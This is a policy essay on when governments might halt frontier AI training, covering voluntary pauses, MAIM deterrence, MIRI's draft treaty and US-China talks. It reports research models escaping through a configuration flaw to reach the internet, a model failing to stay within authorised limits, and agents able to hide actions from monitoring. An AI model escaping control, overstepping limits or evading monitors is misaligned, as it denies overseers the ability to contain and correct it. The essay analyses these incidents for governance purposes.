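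OpenAI stopped training again in September because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It now trains its frontier models without internet access.

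The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

In nearly all these cases, the company stopped because of something a model had done. High capability by itself has mostly led to stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as before release, but reaching that level does not end the run. A government can also verify an escape more easily than a forecast, so an escape is a good trigger for a temporary halt. If the government ordered the company in the test case to pause for two weeks and repair its controls, the order would require no more than OpenAI has done voluntarily.

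But voluntary pauses leave the company to judge its own repairs. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they had not verified this. A government order could require such verification before the company resumed training.

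Competition also makes voluntary pauses unreliable. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it removed that unconditional pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A government can solve part of this problem by giving the same order to every company on its territory, but this doesn't restrain competitors abroad.

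### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results.

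Unlike the power to withdraw a model from the market, the accord's monitoring covers training. But the accord is voluntary, and none of the four commitments requires a company to stop a run, whatever the auditor finds. The companies agree to fix any problems, but the accord sets no deadline or penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The signatories accept only that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

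Several people want Congress to go further. Rozenshtein thinks that if Washington is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a defined process. He quotes an essay Dario Amodei published days before the Fable 5 order, in which Amodei said the government should be able to block the deployment of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for the government to have a similar power over models that pose catastrophic risks.

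Both proposals concern deployment, so the company in the test case could finish its run and use the model internally. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Lori Trahan is revising, may come closer to regulating the run itself. According to Politico's account of the new draft, which Lau and colleagues summarise, it would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Such an audit could give the government evidence for a halt, but Congress would still have to give someone the power to order one.

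## Criteria announced in advance: threats of sabotage and treaty enforcement

The main reason for a government to publish its criteria for acting against training runs, rather than keep them secret, is deterrence. If developers know which runs would prompt action, they can avoid them, and the government doesn't have to act. Publishing also lets other governments object before it acts, and makes it harder for the government to invent a reason afterwards.

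Announcing criteria in advance has disadvantages. A developer may work just below the threshold, and a government may feel it has to carry out its threat to protect its reputation, even if the evidence turns out to be weak.

### Threatening an attack and carrying it out

A threat can be worth making even if carrying it out would do more harm than good. In the earlier example, a strike with a 20% chance of starting a war was worth −1.5 units when the chance of catastrophe was 50%, so the government should not launch it. But if the government threatens the strike and the developer accepts a limit that removes the same 30% of the risk, the result is worth 12.5 units, without an attack. If the government would carry out the threat whenever it failed, making the threat is better than doing nothing as long as it has more than about an 11% chance of working.

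Other policies may still be better. The earlier mixture of talks, inspections and defensive preparations would be worth 6.5 at the same odds, so the threat would need about a 57% chance of working to beat it. The required chance would be higher if the threat made the developer hide its chips or rush.

A rival may also not believe the threat if it knows that, once the threat has failed, the government in this example does better by backing down than by striking. The government could commit in advance to striking, but then it might have to launch an attack it cannot justify.

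In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that it could be right to intend nuclear retaliation, because the intention would probably prevent an attack, even though retaliating would be wrong. Many people reject this because they think it is always wrong to intend to do something wrong. A government can avoid the dispute by threatening only what it could justify doing, such as export controls or a short, reversible interruption. That would also help it comply with the UN Charter, which bans threats of unlawful force.

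### MAIM as a forecast and as a recommendation

The best-known proposal for deterring AI projects is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published in March 2025. They argue that a state will sabotage a rival's project if it expects the project to give the rival overwhelming power, and that states can turn this impulse into stable deterrence.

The first claim is a forecast and the second is a recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the paper does not separate them. A defender of the paper, commenting under their article, conceded that the paper could have been clearer. The defender considers MAIM both a description of a situation in which states can already watch and cripple each other's large AI projects and a recommendation that they keep those projects vulnerable, for example by concentrating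 compute in known places and not fortifying it.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later examined the forecast separately from the recommendation. The recommendation needs its own defence even if the forecast is right, because states' willingness to sabotage one another does not show that they should.

The threatened responses form an escalation ladder from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The target can back down after each step, and the attacker can find out whether a milder measure is enough.

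The name MAIM is a play on Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear arrangement in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, however, the response is supposed to come before the feared attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this pre-emption and compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions it is prevention, because a training run is not an imminent attack.

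Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are wrong to hold MAIM to the standards of nuclear deterrence, which requires a victim to know who attacked it and to have enough weapons left to retaliate. MAIM requires neither, because the risk of sabotage may deter even a developer that could never identify the saboteur. But they also think early sabotage would signal growing alarm, which it cannot do if the developer mistakes it for a technical fault.

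### Seven conditions for deterrence

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Others believe that it is able to carry out the threat.
5. Others believe that it is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the other side could gain.
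7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI finds MAIM weakest on the first three. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI thinks this would leave very little time to respond, because a developer could quickly switch AIs from writing ordinary software to doing AI research or building a cyberweapon.

An earlier line would be hard to define. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too, even if its developer never intended that. Developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, and they can extend those abilities after training by giving the model better tools. A state could therefore approach the line in steps so small that no single one seemed to justify a response. Wildeford and Delaney similarly object that AI development, unlike a nuclear launch, provides no clear signal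 of when to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but expect states to clarify their lines through continuing talks.

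The power grid is a poor comparison, however. A state does not bring down another country's grid by accident, whereas an AI company may automate its research simply by adopting better tools. Vague laws also work partly because courts decide what they mean. If the United States and China disagreed about whether a company had fully automated its research, no court could settle the dispute.

#### Seeing whether the line has been crossed

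Wildeford and Delaney doubt that outsiders could see enough to judge how dangerous a state's AI projects are. A state might hide its data centres or spread its computing over many sites, and even an open project might not reveal how dangerous its model was. MIRI adds that the argument for MAIM is circular, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect threats of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but states may need inspections to know when to carry out the threats.

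In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings, and that most AI companies have weak security. They also say that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. These are good answers to the worry that a large project might go unnoticed, but weaker evidence that spies could tell how capable an unfinished model was.

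States could partly avoid the circularity by making refusing an inspection the red line, at least for data centres they can already see. Everyone would know when a state had refused. But innocent states also refuse inspections, so the announced response would have to be mild, such as a delay to further chip deliveries.

#### Whether the threat is credible

MIRI thinks sabotage would probably slow an AI project without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier copy. Attacks designed to destroy hardware would have to reach different kinds of chips run by different organisations, and operators could switch off the power before the damage spread. In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept making progress.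 MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample. The model of destroyed compute discussed earlier also suggests that attacks usually cause delay.

A state might also be unwilling to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American threat as a success for vague red lines. If that threat deters attacks on the power grid as well as they suggest, it may also deter China from sabotaging American AI projects. MAIM would then restrain China much more than the United States.

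MIRI thinks an escalation ladder may help a state prove its resolve, because the state can begin with small steps. But these steps could lead to war if the target answers each one with a slightly harsher one.

#### Whether the threat is strong enough

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state would lose its programme whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja). The state may therefore see little to lose by going ahead.

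Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state and the project costs 5. If sabotage has a 90% chance of stopping the project, going ahead is still worth 5 (10% of 100, less 5). Sabotage would need more than a 95% chance of success to deter the state. If rivals would also impose sanctions costing 20, the required chance falls to 75%.

The threat of sabotage alone deters by denial, because it makes a state's AI project less likely to succeed. Sanctions add deterrence by punishment, which makes the state worse off even if the project succeeds. MIRI doubts that denial would be enough against a state that believed its survival was at stake, and thinks MAIM would have to rely on broader attacks. Those attacks would be more dangerous, and harder to justify because more of their victims would have nothing to do with AI.

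Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. The threats could steer it towards less risky methods and force it to spend money protecting its data centres. If it also rejected talks and inspections, others would have clear evidence of its belligerence.

Steering a developer away from fully automated research would be a benefit, but forcing it to spend on protection might backfire. In the example, if spending an extra 10 on protection lowers the chance of successful sabotage to 70%, going ahead is worth 15 instead of 5. A state might also protect its data centres because it fears attack, so such protection is weak evidence that it plans to attack anyone.

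MIRI leaves the last condition open. Leaders often dislike gambling with large investments, which would make them easier to deter. But they may take unusual risks if they fear a rival will dominate them, and governments may hesitate to restrain private companies that seem to be their best chance of winning.

#### Whether MAIM would make war more likely

Rehman and colleagues also warn that a state might attack too early because it misjudged a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja think clearer threats, talks and verification would make such a war less likely.

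This is a good reply to anyone who compares MAIM with a world in which nobody fears a rival's AI. But MAIM also has to be better than other ways of managing the race. Two of the RAND critics have since worked on the alternatives discussed earlier: Mazarr on restraint and resilience, and Mueller, with Frelinger, on the rideout strategy. States could also hold talks and agree on inspections without threatening sabotage.

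Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would accept inspections without such pressure. The Cuban missile crisis gives some support for this view, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and agreed to a partial nuclear test ban in the year after it. But the crisis is a poor model for getting governments to negotiate, because it could also have ended in nuclear war.

Wildeford and Delaney observed that governments saw training a model as legitimate but did not see firing missiles at a data centre that way. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, and argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war.

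Events in 2026 weakened one half of the old norm. The Intercept (2026) calls Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. According to Moffet and Travers, American and Israeli forces responded on 5 March by bombing at least two data centres in Tehran. But these attacks took place during a war that had already begun for other reasons, so they are little evidence that governments now regard a training run as a reason to start a war.

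### From a call for airstrikes to a draft treaty

MIRI suggests drawing the red line much earlier, at chip production or at the concentration of compute that frontier training needs. These are easier to monitor, but limiting them would delay some of AI's benefits. States would probably accept such limits only as part of a treaty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky called for such a treaty in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He wanted a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and wrote that if a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was prepared to accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

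Critics objected that Yudkowsky was proposing to risk nuclear war, a known danger, to prevent a speculative one, and some readers took the article as encouragement to violence. He replied that he meant force used by states under an agreement. The objection about nuclear war is harder to answer. Yudkowsky believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, but the proposal looks much worse to someone who thinks the risk is 5%.

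In November 2025, MIRI researchers turned the idea into Article XII of their draft agreement, which authorises "Protective Actions". Scher and colleagues state the threat openly because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, and because a written rule can include limits against abuse. The article's main provisions are these:

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is pursuing superintelligence in violation of its rules, or imminently intends to. |
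| Evidence | The evidence must be "credible". |
| Earlier steps | Except in emergencies, members first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. |
| Permitted measures | Cyber operations, seizure of chips, and military action against AI hardware or facilities, as a last resort. |
| Limits | The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must not serve as a pretext for conquest or regime change. |
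| Bystanders | Members minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". |
| Public statement | The acting state explains its purpose, names its targets and says what would make it stop, at once or as soon as security permits. |
| End | It stops when the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, when the chips or other key assets are surrendered or destroyed, or when it decides itself that the threat is over. |
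| Reprisals | Members do not retaliate against an action that meets these requirements. |
| Review | The agreement's Executive Council reviews every action and can recommend penalties for misuse. |

Breaking the draft's limits on training runs and unmonitored clusters does not by itself trigger Article XII, which also requires that the activity be "aimed at" superintelligence. A company that hid 20 chips to design drugs would break the agreement without meeting this condition. The condition protects minor offenders, but it brings back the problem of proving what a hidden cluster is for.

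"Credible" could mean anything from reasonable suspicion to near certainty. A single member can act on its own judgement without the Council's prior approval. A better version would set a minimum probability for each kind of measure, with a higher one for an airstrike than for a seizure.

The clause on bystanders is too weak, because the international rule against excessive civilian harm applies whatever the mission requires.

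Before they act, members can also use the agreement's procedures for resolving doubts. If one member raises a concern about another, the accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council then orders a challenge inspection, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. These deadlines are short for diplomacy, but a hidden cluster could finish a small forbidden run in a few days. The procedures would work much better for larger runs that take months.

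The Council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would keep their own intelligence services and might still detect a violation, but the agreement would then leave them close to the situation MAIM describes.

### What a treaty would make easier to justify

A treaty would help most with evidence. Members would have to declare their large clusters and let them be monitored, so investigators could concentrate on undeclared sites. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum, and a refused inspection would be stronger evidence than it is now.

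Treaty members would have agreed on the usual steps to take before using force, so it would be easier to judge whether force was a last resort. A developer that knew of the ban in advance would also have less reason to complain when a government stopped it, but that notice would not make its technicians and guards any more legitimate as targets.

The legal benefit mostly applies to action between members. States have sometimes agreed to intervention in advance, as in the African Union's founding treaty of 2000, which lets the Union intervene in a member state in grave circumstances such as genocide. But under Article 103 of the UN Charter, states' duties under the Charter override those under other treaties, so members of the AI agreement could not use it to give themselves a right to bomb an outsider. Article XII of the agreement relies on the right of self-defence, which does not normally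 cover an attack on a training run.

A member that withdraws would remain subject to Protective Actions. It must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters before it leaves. These terms could discourage a state from joining just to build up its chip industry and then leave. They may also make some governments reluctant to join at all, although non-members would be subject to Protective Actions too.

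A treaty may make a strike unnecessary by deterring violations. If deterrence fails, the government still has to justify the attack by its likely effects, because the treaty does not make a strike more likely to succeed or less likely to start a war.

### A nuclear-armed state outside the treaty

A treaty cannot create legal duties for a state that has not joined it, but members can try to influence that state, even if it is a nuclear power, without attacking it. They can offer it security and access to AI, and use trade to put pressure on it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would sell AI chips and the machines that make them only to one another, and could stop outsiders from renting chips in member countries.

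Chip denial would work slowly and might not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. Suppose an outsider can buy no new chips and loses a third of its existing ones every year. If its algorithms improve at the estimated rate, the amount of training it can effectively do still doubles each year. If they improve by a factor of only 1.5, that amount stays the same. This is one reason the draft also restricts research, though an outsider could continue research on its own even if members stopped publishing theirs.

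The draft treaty depends on the United States and China both joining. Together they might be able to pressure a smaller nuclear power into accepting its limits, especially one without advanced chip factories. If either stayed out, the treaty could not restrain it, and the other would have little reason to accept the limits.

### American planning and talks with China

*Superpowers and AGI*, the August 2026 report by CNAS, asks what the United States and China would do if AI that matched human performance were close or already existed. It divides the contest into four phases:

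1. Both states are pursuing human-level AI.
2. One state is on the verge of it.
3. One state has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

The pressure to intervene would probably be strongest in the second phase, when one state might think it had a last chance to stop the other. But CNAS warns that the phases may blur together, so a government could not safely use "on the verge" as its red line.

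Besides proposing an exercise on intervening against China, CNAS wants the United States to develop a technical way to track the inputs to human-level AI and the performance of frontier systems. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, wants the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to start working out how much they would have to know before an intervention was justified. He has also warned that bombing Chinese data centres would cross a major threshold in US-China relations.

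Setting a standard of evidence before a crisis is a good idea, because officials under pressure may be tempted to lower it. The exercise should also include cases where the right decision is to do nothing. If China is about to build a dangerous system in every scenario, the players will get no practice at recognising a false alarm.

False alarms are a serious possibility. CNAS finds that human-level AI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. American officials who assumed that Chinese companies shared that goal could mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance. Chinese officials, in turn, could fail to see why Washington was alarmed.

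CNAS also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article counted stealing weights as a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft would cause much less damage than bombing and might reduce the fear of domination. But it would do nothing to prevent loss of control, and it would give a second government a dangerous model.

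President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions. On 25 September, after another summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China, in its statement the next day, called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

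An incident channel could prevent the kind of mistake that RAND's players risked making when they did not know whether China or runaway AI agents had attacked the United States. If a company lost control of its agents, its government could warn the other side before that side retaliated. The dialogue would be a suitable place to discuss red lines, but the two governments could start with something less contentious, such as notifying each other of training runs above an agreed size. These notices would reveal little about a model's abilities, but an unannounced large run would then be a reason to ask questions.
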